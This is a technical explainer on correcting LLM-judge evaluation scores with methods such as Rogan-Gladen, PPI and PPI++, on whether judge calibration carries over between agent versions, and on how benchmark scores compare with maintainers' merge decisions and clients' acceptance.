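Equal numbers of successes and failures are not always the best use of a labelling budget. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge, the narrowest interval comes from

labelled failures / labelled successes ≈ (1 / raw rate − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-fail rate)

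With a raw rate of 60% and the same judge, the ratio is about 1.15, so 200 labels should cover about 107 failures and 93 successes. At a raw rate of 40%, the split should be 144 failures and 56 successes. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, they suggest a pilot with about 10 runs of each kind.

This rule divides the labels by true outcome, which is unknown until someone labels the run. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a developer has to label about 500 runs to find 100 failures. The developer already has the judge's verdicts, so may be tempted to label 100 judged passes and 100 judged failures instead.

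Annotators can label equal numbers of runs that the judge passed and failed, but the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity then give the wrong values. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 runs, of which 450 succeeded, and fails 400, of which 50 succeeded. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. If annotators label 100 runs from each group, they would find about 75 successes among the passes and 12 or 13 among the fails. Because this sample overrepresents judged failures, sensitivity would appear to be 86% and specificity 78%. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a success rate of about 60%, the same as the uncorrected score, when the true rate is 50%.

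The right calculation weights each group by its actual size:

true rate = 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 12.5% = 50%

This calculation doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. By a standard result in survey sampling, the best way to split the labels between judged passes and judged failures is in proportion to each group's size times √(s (1 − s)), where s is the share of actual successes in the group. Here about two thirds of the labels should go to judged passes. The shares of successes change when the agent gets better or worse, so the calculation applies only to the batch of runs from which the developer drew the labels.

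### How the correction performs

In simulations with 1,000 judged runs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

They then estimated how often each of six models wins on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

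Correction improved the rankings with one judge but made them worse with another. Over 100 random divisions of the data, raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never ranked the six models correctly, while corrected verdicts did so 37 times. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw order was right 86 times and the corrected order only 46 times. GPT-4.1's errors had hardly affected the raw order, so the correction mostly added noise from the small calibration set. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected order was right 75 times and the raw order 61 times.

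### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), usually shortened to PPI. The developer has people label a random sample of the runs, then adjusts the judge's average by the difference between people and judge on that sample:

PPI estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

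If the judge passes 60% of the unlabelled runs, and on the labelled runs it passes 56% while people pass 46%, the estimate is 60% − (56% − 46%) = 50%.

An inaccurate judge can make this worse than using the human labels alone, because the measured difference is itself noisy. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

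With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The weight with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

where n is the number of labelled runs and N the number of unlabelled ones.

The idea is easier to see in an example. Suppose people labelled 100 runs, with the results below, and the judge graded 1,000 more.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
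|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| People fail | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The judge passed 56% of the labelled runs but 60% of the others, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too few successes. People passed 73% of the runs that the judge passed and 11% of those it failed, so each extra judged pass raises the expected number of successes by about 0.62. PPI++ divides this by 1 + 100/1,000 because the judge's average on the 1,000 runs is also uncertain, which gives λ = 0.56. The PPI++ estimate is therefore 46% + 0.56 × 4% ≈ 48%.

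The same data give five different answers:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±3 points |
| Human labels alone | 46% | ±10 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 53% | ±13 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±9 points |
| PPI++ | 48% | ±8 points |

The last four are compatible with one another. The raw score has the smallest margin because that margin ignores the judge's errors.

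### Why PPI++ is usually more precise

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods mathematically in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

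The main reason is that Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the labelled runs succeeded. That number is good evidence of the agent's success rate, and it is especially useful when the judge is poor. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the average of the human labels. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so its estimate becomes unstable.

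Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with 1%, 5% or 10% of them labelled. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and each comparison had 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals in this test were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

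These results strongly favor PPI++ over Rogan-Gladen, but they don't show that the judges were useful. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, the human votes alone give a standard 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges apparently added no precision. That isn't surprising, because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the runs being scored. For example, if only 25% of the runs in a calibration set succeed, the judge with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.7 specificity passes 45% of them, so PPI subtracts 20 points from every raw score. An agent with a raw rate of 60% would get 40%, although its true rate is 50%. Rogan-Gladen still returns 50%, because it does not use the calibration set's success rate. But it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs, and *Transport-Safe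 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this when those runs come from another agent.

### When to use the human labels alone

If people label a random sample of an agent's runs, the average of those labels is already an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate. Adding the judge's scores is worthwhile only if it makes that estimate more precise.

The Rogan-Gladen correction often gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In the earlier example with 500 labels, the corrected interval was 42% to 58%. If those 500 runs were a random sample, the labels alone would give 46% to 54%. Lee and colleagues calculate that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan-Gladen can be more precise than the labels alone, and even then only for some success rates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition,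 though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

With PPI++, the gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, ρ². For pass/fail verdicts,

ρ² = J² × true (1 − true) / [raw (1 − raw)]

and, as Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, explains, n labels among a total of T runs are worth as much as

n / [1 − ρ² (1 − n/T)]

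labels without a judge. In the example with 100 labels and 1,100 runs in total, ρ² is 0.38, so the labels are worth about 153. With unlimited judged runs, the most that each label can be worth is 1 / (1 − ρ²). The table works this out for four judges, using the error rates and success rates given earlier.

| Judge | ρ² | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Invented judge that misses 12 of 20 failures | 0.25 | 1.3 labels |
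| Judge with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.7 specificity, half the runs successful | 0.38 | 1.6 labels |
| GPT-4o on web runs | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |
| Gemini 3 Flash on phone runs | 0.67 | 3.0 labels |

The judge in the top row is 86% accurate, but it can make 50 labels only as useful as 67. Labelling another 17 runs may well be easier than maintaining the judge, unless the team also needs the judge for something else, such as finding runs to investigate.

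Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where each label is worth about 1.5 times as much as it would be without the judge, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. They are reasonable defaults, but the decision also depends on the price of a label. Needing 20% fewer labels is attractive if a lawyer takes two hours to check each run.

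The savings in labels are limited for agents that rarely fail. Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that removes its bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and a judge gets 95% of verdicts right, the judge makes as many errors as the agent has failures, so its verdicts give little information about the failure rate. In experiments, savings above one half were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

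Very small samples cause a different problem, because PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that for normally distributed scores, PPI++ is worse than using the labels alone unless ρ² exceeds 1 / (n − 2). With 20 labels that threshold is about 0.06, so most usable judges meet it. The confidence intervals are a bigger concern. On a protein dataset with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the standard PPI++ intervals contained the true value 87% of the time instead of 95%. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half fixed most of this.

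The judge also needs to grade many more runs than people do. In one analysis in *Prediction-Powered Inference* with only 1,000 unlabelled items, ordinary PPI needed 869 labels to reach a conclusion that could be reached with 652 labels alone.

### Keeping the labelled sample honest

All these calculations assume that people choose runs for labeling at random or by a rule that the analysis accounts for. A team that labels the runs where the judge looked wrong will overestimate the judge's error rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results do not influence which runs people label next. Newer versions allow such influence.

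Developers must not improve the judge's prompt on the runs they use for the correction. If they read the judge's mistakes on 50 labelled runs and reword the prompt until most disappear, the judge will look more accurate on those runs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks as a violation and recommends a separate set of labelled runs for developing the judge. The sample left for the correction should have at least 30 labels for each agent or version being compared.

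A judge that agrees with every label in such a sample still needs a correction, because a judge that errs on 5% of runs has about a 21% chance of making no mistakes on 30. PPI would treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary runs, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, so that the interval reflects some uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

A judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on a popular scale. Tests on its uncorrected verdicts found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the expected false alarm rate was 5%.

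### What the correction converges to

Correction changes the average score but not the individual verdicts, so a team that wants to fix the agent's failures still has to find the false passes another way.

Correction moves the average score toward the one annotators would have given if they had labeled every run. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human labels as the truth and assume that annotators have settled any disagreements. When the labels are wrong, correction can make an accurate score inaccurate.

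Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, but annotators overlook a policy violation in 10 of the 50 failures, so they label 60 runs as successes. A judge that catches every violation reports the true rate of 50%. Compared with the labels, it seems to have wrongly failed 10 of 60 successful runs, so its measured sensitivity is 83% and its measured specificity is 100%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives 0.50 / 0.83 = 60%, and PPI also gives 60%. More labels from the same annotators would narrow the confidence interval around 60% without correcting the error.

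## Does a judge checked on one agent stay accurate on the next?

A judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on one version of an agent, can be used to correct the scores of later versions only if both rates stay the same across versions. Reusing them avoids the expense of labelling a new calibration set for each version. In tests with coding, web and customer-service agents, however, the rates often differed between agents, and correcting scores with another agent's rates usually made comparisons worse than leaving the scores alone.

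### How a borrowed correction invents a difference

Suppose two agents each truly succeed in half their runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 for the old agent and 0.64 for the new one, perhaps because the new agent's failures look more like successes.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 63% |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 50% | 55% |
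| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The judge's leniency toward the new agent creates a gap of 3 points. The correction divides this gap by Youden's J, which is 0.6 for the old agent, and so increases it to 5 points. More labels from the old agent would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this gap.

The same correction helps when the agents really are far apart. If the new agent truly succeeds in 70% of its runs, its raw rate is about 74%, so the raw gap is 14 points when the true gap is 20. The borrowed correction gives 23. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives both errors:

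error in the raw gap = δ − (1 − J) × true gap

error in the corrected gap = δ / J

Here δ is the difference between the new agent's raw rate and the raw rate it would have if the old error rates still applied. The correction removes the second term, which shrinks real differences, but magnifies δ. Successive versions of an agent are often close in quality, so there may be little shrinkage to remove.

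### Thirty-five coding agents

Statisticians call errors "differential" when their rates depend on the group being measured. To measure how differential judges' errors are, Li used 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software issues and are scored by the project's tests. All 35 agents used the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the agents' patches for 250 issues. They saw the issue and the patch but not the tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so the main analysis leaves it out.

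Li fixed the hypotheses and 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting these verdicts. The plan is in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when it was written, and the outage forced Li to change it. But Li reports two failed predictions, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

The judges' false-pass rates varied by agent, with Gemini passing between 7.5% and 95% of failed patches and GPT-6 Sol between 2% and 69%. Some of this variation arises because agents fail on different issues, and some agents had few failures. Li compared patches for the same issue with the same test result to account for this. All three judges still passed some agents' patches more often than others', and they passed failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. In a later test with eight agents built on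 another scaffold, OpenHands, false passes again rose with the agent's success rate. That test used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

The reason is unclear. The judges in the main test never saw the agents' final messages, so the cause there can't be that stronger agents write more persuasive ones. In a separate randomized experiment, adding an agent's final message to its patch changed the false-pass rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Advani found that confident language did sway judges of customer-service runs, where the judge has no patch to examine.

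Failures by strong agents might also be closer to a correct solution. Li predicted that judges would pass more failed patches on issues that many other agents had solved, but they passed fewer. The tests could also be wrong more often for strong agents. GPT-5.5, which was also given the maintainers' fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had passed. It did not disagree more often for stronger agents, but no person has checked its labels yet.

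### Two errors that partly cancel

Despite these large differences in error rates, the raw-score gap between successive versions was off by only 3.8 points on average, because two errors partly cancelled. The judges' leniency toward stronger agents inflated the newer version's measured improvement by an average of 6.8 points, while their general difficulty telling good patches from bad ones shrank it by about 4.

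A borrowed correction removes the shrinkage but also magnifies the exaggeration. With a J of one third, which is typical of the better judges here, 6.8 points become about 20. The actual average error after correction was 19.5 points. Li also found this problem, to different degrees, in the expert-labelled web runs from AgentRewardBench and in τ-bench conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

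| Runs | Average error of the raw gap | After a borrowed correction | Comparisons made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 58.3% of 180 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 59 of 60 |
| τ-bench airline | about 7 points | 28 points | 8 of 8 |
| τ-bench retail | about 11 points | 46 points | 8 of 8 |

Correction also adds noise, so Li isolated that effect by simulating judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. On the web runs, a borrowed correction reduced the average error by about 15% with the simulated judges but increased it by 55% with the real ones. On SWE-bench, the error grew by about 70% with the simulated judges and fivefold with the real ones. The coding judges' low J therefore explains part of the increase on SWE-bench, but differential error explains most of it.

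Uncorrected judge scores can also be misleading. In 8 of the 60 SWE-bench comparisons, the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. After one update to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, its test-based success rate fell by 0.4 points, but two judges estimated improvements of 8 and 10 points.

The most serious reversal came from τ-bench's retail tasks, where GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check but 17.8 points above it by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. In successful conversations, Claude did this about seven times on average, and GPT-4o about 0.5 times. When Sol rejected successful conversations, it cited this rule in 32% of Claude's cases and none of GPT-4o's. The benchmark's score ignores the rule, so Sol was partly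 applying a different standard. A company that cares about the rule might prefer Sol's standard, but it would have to decide that before calibrating the judge.

### Equal J does not mean equal errors

Fiedler shows how a shared calibration can go wrong even when it passes a reasonable check. Two judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points according to one judge, Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

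| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind when it was 5 points ahead. PPI++ gave the correct winner, but its interval did not contain the true lead. These results come from answers to exam questions rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

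Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the two models. In biology it differed by −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In math the interval included zero, but the shared calibration still gave a confident wrong answer.

A stable J is necessary but not sufficient for applying one agent's correction to another. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. A judge with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.7 specificity on one agent, and 0.8 for both on another, has a J of 0.6 each time. If both agents succeed half the time, the judge gives them raw success rates of 60% and 50%, and correcting both with the first agent's values produces a false gap of 17 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

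Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if the labels still come from another agent. Fiedler proves that PPI++ then needs a weight of 1/J to be unbiased, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the table, PPI++ does better because it uses labels for each model's own answers.

### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether a judge's calibration holds for each new system. The developer first uses labelled answers from a base system to learn what quality to expect at each judge score. People then label 50 to 200 answers from the new system, and the developer averages the differences between these labels and the quality predicted from the judge's scores. If the average is close to zero, the developer can keep the old calibration. If not, the developer should recalibrate or refuse to report an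 absolute score.

One study tested this on 4,961 chatbot prompts, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and Llama 3.3 70B as the base system. The calibration carried over to a second copy of the base system, a version with a different prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but still ranked that system last. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so these results show agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

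Passing the test is limited evidence, because the test would often miss a 5-point error like the one in the example. With the judge from the first example, 100 labels measure the average difference only to within about 8 points, and 200 to within 5.5. A developer with those 100 labels also no longer needs the old calibration, because PPI++ can estimate the success rate from them with about the same margin of error.

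The test can also fail just because the new system succeeds more or less often than the old one. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle this change. Landesberg and Narayan checked this on pairs of chatbot answers by changing the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%. Their own method was off by 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen correction was off by less than 1.

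### When reuse is reasonable

The savings from reuse grow with every version. Ten versions need 2,000 labels if each has its own set of 200, but only 200 if they share one set. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, labelling 5% of the base system's answers and reusing that calibration for all five systems cost one fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 grade everything. This method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. At the same prices, labelling 5% of every system's answers would have cost about a ninth as much as full grading, so most of the savings came from using a cheap judge. Reuse would account for a larger share of the savings with expensive human labels.

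Stable error rates are most plausible when the new agent is nearly the same as the old one, the judge has a high J and its input plainly shows whether the agent succeeded. Even a fairly large change of agent can be harmless. In Li's analysis of the web runs, the judges treated GPT-4o's runs much like other agents' runs on the same tasks, although they were too lenient with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and too harsh on Llama 3.3's. On the part of SWE-bench that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to grade, its average error was 3.5 points with no correction and only 5.2 with a borrowed one, a far better result than for the other three judges.

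Reusing a judge also makes more sense when a mistake does little harm. A team choosing which of ten prompts to test further can tolerate an error of a few points if the best and worst prompts are 20 points apart. The same error could change the decision on whether to replace the current agent with a slightly better one.

### Newer models, other languages and other prompts

Judges trained specifically for grading may become less accurate as the models they grade improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a hard math problem. Judges trained on answers from weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were always less accurate on answers from stronger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. Outdated training was part of the cause, because training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points.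 Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as the original judges did. Most judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

A change of language can reduce a judge's accuracy less if someone adapts and rechecks the judge. Caciolai and colleagues translated a benchmark whose original judge had only English examples in its prompt, so the judge could reject a correct message for being in another language. They rewrote the prompt and got the high agreement with human labels described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in the other languages, and they attributed 55% of the drop to the agent, 35% to translation mistakes and 10% to grading errors.

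However, their check used translations of the same runs, which kept the agent's actions fixed, even though agents act differently in other languages. In those languages, all three agents whose behavior they studied spent more of their tool calls looking things up and fewer making changes. Testing whether the judge handles that behavior equally well requires labels on runs that took place in each language.

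A judge's error rate can differ even between two prompts given to the same model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about things that don't exist, such as an invented film, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses, depending on the follow-up prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance.

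A larger check on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. By the judge's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. The reference labels put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the true increase remains uncertain, but the example shows that a judge with a high overall F1 can still be unreliable for measuring the difference between two conditions. The same problem could arise when a team compares two system prompts for one agent.

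### When to relabel

Together, these findings suggest a rule based on what has changed:

| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, prompt, tools or settings | Label runs of the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen tasks |
| The judge's model, prompt or input | Run the new judge on the existing labelled runs |
| The mix of tasks | Reweight the existing labels, and add labels for task types that are new or rare |
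| The language or type of user | Label new runs from that group |
| The definition of success | Relabel the existing runs before using them again |
| No known change | Rerun the judge regularly on a fixed labelled set |

A team can usually check a new judge against its existing labels, because whether a run succeeded does not depend on which judge grades it. The labeled runs must still represent the current agent and tasks, and the team must not have used them to improve the new judge's prompt.

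A judge's accuracy can depend on the task mix because some tasks may be harder for it to grade. Suppose its specificity is 0.9 on refunds and 0.5 on exchanges. If exchanges grow from 20% to 50% of all failed runs, its overall specificity falls from 0.82 to 0.70, although neither the judge nor the agent has changed.

Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of agent runs will reveal an unannounced update by the model's provider, but it can't detect errors that a new agent causes, because the set includes none of that agent's runs.

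For a new agent, Li recommends using the judge's scores to choose which comparisons to label, then basing the release decision on a PPI++ estimate from the labelled pairs. Trustworthy confidence intervals need at least about 40 tasks. Li also advises publishing the judge's error rates for each version and testing whether seeing the agent's own report changes the judge's verdicts.

The judge saves few labels when the goal is to compare two versions of an agent. The versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, and only the tasks where their outcomes differ help show which is better. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench, the confidence interval from PPI++ was only 5% narrower than the one from the labels alone. In Li's example of a 300-task benchmark, two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. Detecting the 5-point difference with 80%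 power takes about 217 labelled pairs without a judge and 202 with one.

A team that can't label any runs before a release can still calculate how large a change in the judge's error rates would explain the result. If half of the runs fail, a 3-point gain in raw score could come entirely from the judge's specificity being 6 points lower on the new agent. Differences several times that size were common on SWE-bench, so a 3-point gain is very weak evidence of an improvement. Explaining a 15-point gain the same way would require a 30-point difference in specificity.

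## Do evaluation scores predict what developers and users need?

A judge that makes no errors can still produce a misleading score if the task leaves out what users care about. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug by copying the same forty lines into six files. Every test passes, so the pass verdict is correct. The developer who maintains the program may still refuse the change, because the next bug in those lines will need six repairs. Detecting this kind of problem requires criterion evidence, which compares scores with results that matter outside the test, such as whether a maintainer accepts the code, a client accepts the work or a customer has to call again.

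### Would maintainers merge the code?

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written code changes for 95 issues. According to METR's appendix, 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a separate check. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

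The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's automated checks and had to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

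The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, all of which had been merged originally. METR attributed the shortfall to noise in maintainers' decisions and divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Those gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would merge a fix for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore merged roughly 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

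Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a reviewer with 68% sensitivity and 100% specificity. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good change but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the share of test-passing AI changes that deserved merging would fall from 58% to about 51%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than METR's published standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because that figure leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline.

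Ignoring missing tests made the review easier on the agents. But the human changes may have had an advantage too, because they had already been through review once and a maintainer might have recognized some of them. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the gap there could reflect one strict reviewer.

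### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed

METR asked maintainers to choose the main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons point to different faults in the score. If a change passes the tests without fixing the issue, the tests gave a false pass, and better tests might catch the failure. SWE-bench's tests have known defects. If the change works but is badly written, the tests measured correctness accurately but, in Messick's terms, left out part of the construct, because the maintainer also wanted well-written code.

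The reasons for failure changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models on quality, which may have affected its rank. For each model, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models when judged by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last when judged by maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are short, so the change in rank is suggestive at best.

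METR cautions that its study does not show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The agents submitted one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while a human contributor would normally revise the change. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at release, and it reversed for scikit-learn.

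### Newer coding agents

The models in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The nearest equivalent for newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria and marked some as "blockers", meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. An agent scores zero on a task if it misses any blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

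Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the June 2026 launch, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores differ from merge rates because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score. If the model used similar settings throughout, the figures imply a score of roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, so the choice of tasks affects the score as much as the standard does.

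One task asked for a new function to print warnings. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer had made this a blocker because the two parts of the message could go to different places if someone later changed the function.

This benchmark comes closer than SWE-bench to measuring what maintainers want, but it predicts their decisions rather than recording them. Its criteria were fixed before the agents wrote their code, and a language model grades some of the criteria and adapts some of the tests to the agent's solution. Having maintainers review a sample of the finished changes blind, as METR did, would show how well the criteria predict their decisions.

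### A merge is also an imperfect criterion

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agent-written refactoring changes it examined. This is much higher than METR's figure, but the two figures cover different changes. People can also choose which of an agent's attempts to submit and ask for revisions. Many of the merged changes introduced new code-quality warnings, often while removing old ones.

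A maintainer may merge a change without checking that it works as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower on the main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. Another possible criterion is how long code survives after merging, though *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the way researchers measure survival can determine the result.

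Reviewers also respond to whether a person or an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they were to accept a change without more explanation once it had passed automated checks. For routine cleanup, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the change and 73.6% when an AI had. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. Some of this caution may be sensible, but it means that live merge rates reflect attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the code. This is why it matters that METR hid authorship from maintainers, even if they could sometimes guess it.

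### Would a client accept the work?

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* applies a similar standard to freelance work. It contains 240 projects that Upwork freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators each compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

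When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects.

These evaluators are not the original clients, and the projects exclude work that requires talking to a client, such as customer service or tutoring. The evaluators reportedly agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree about as often.

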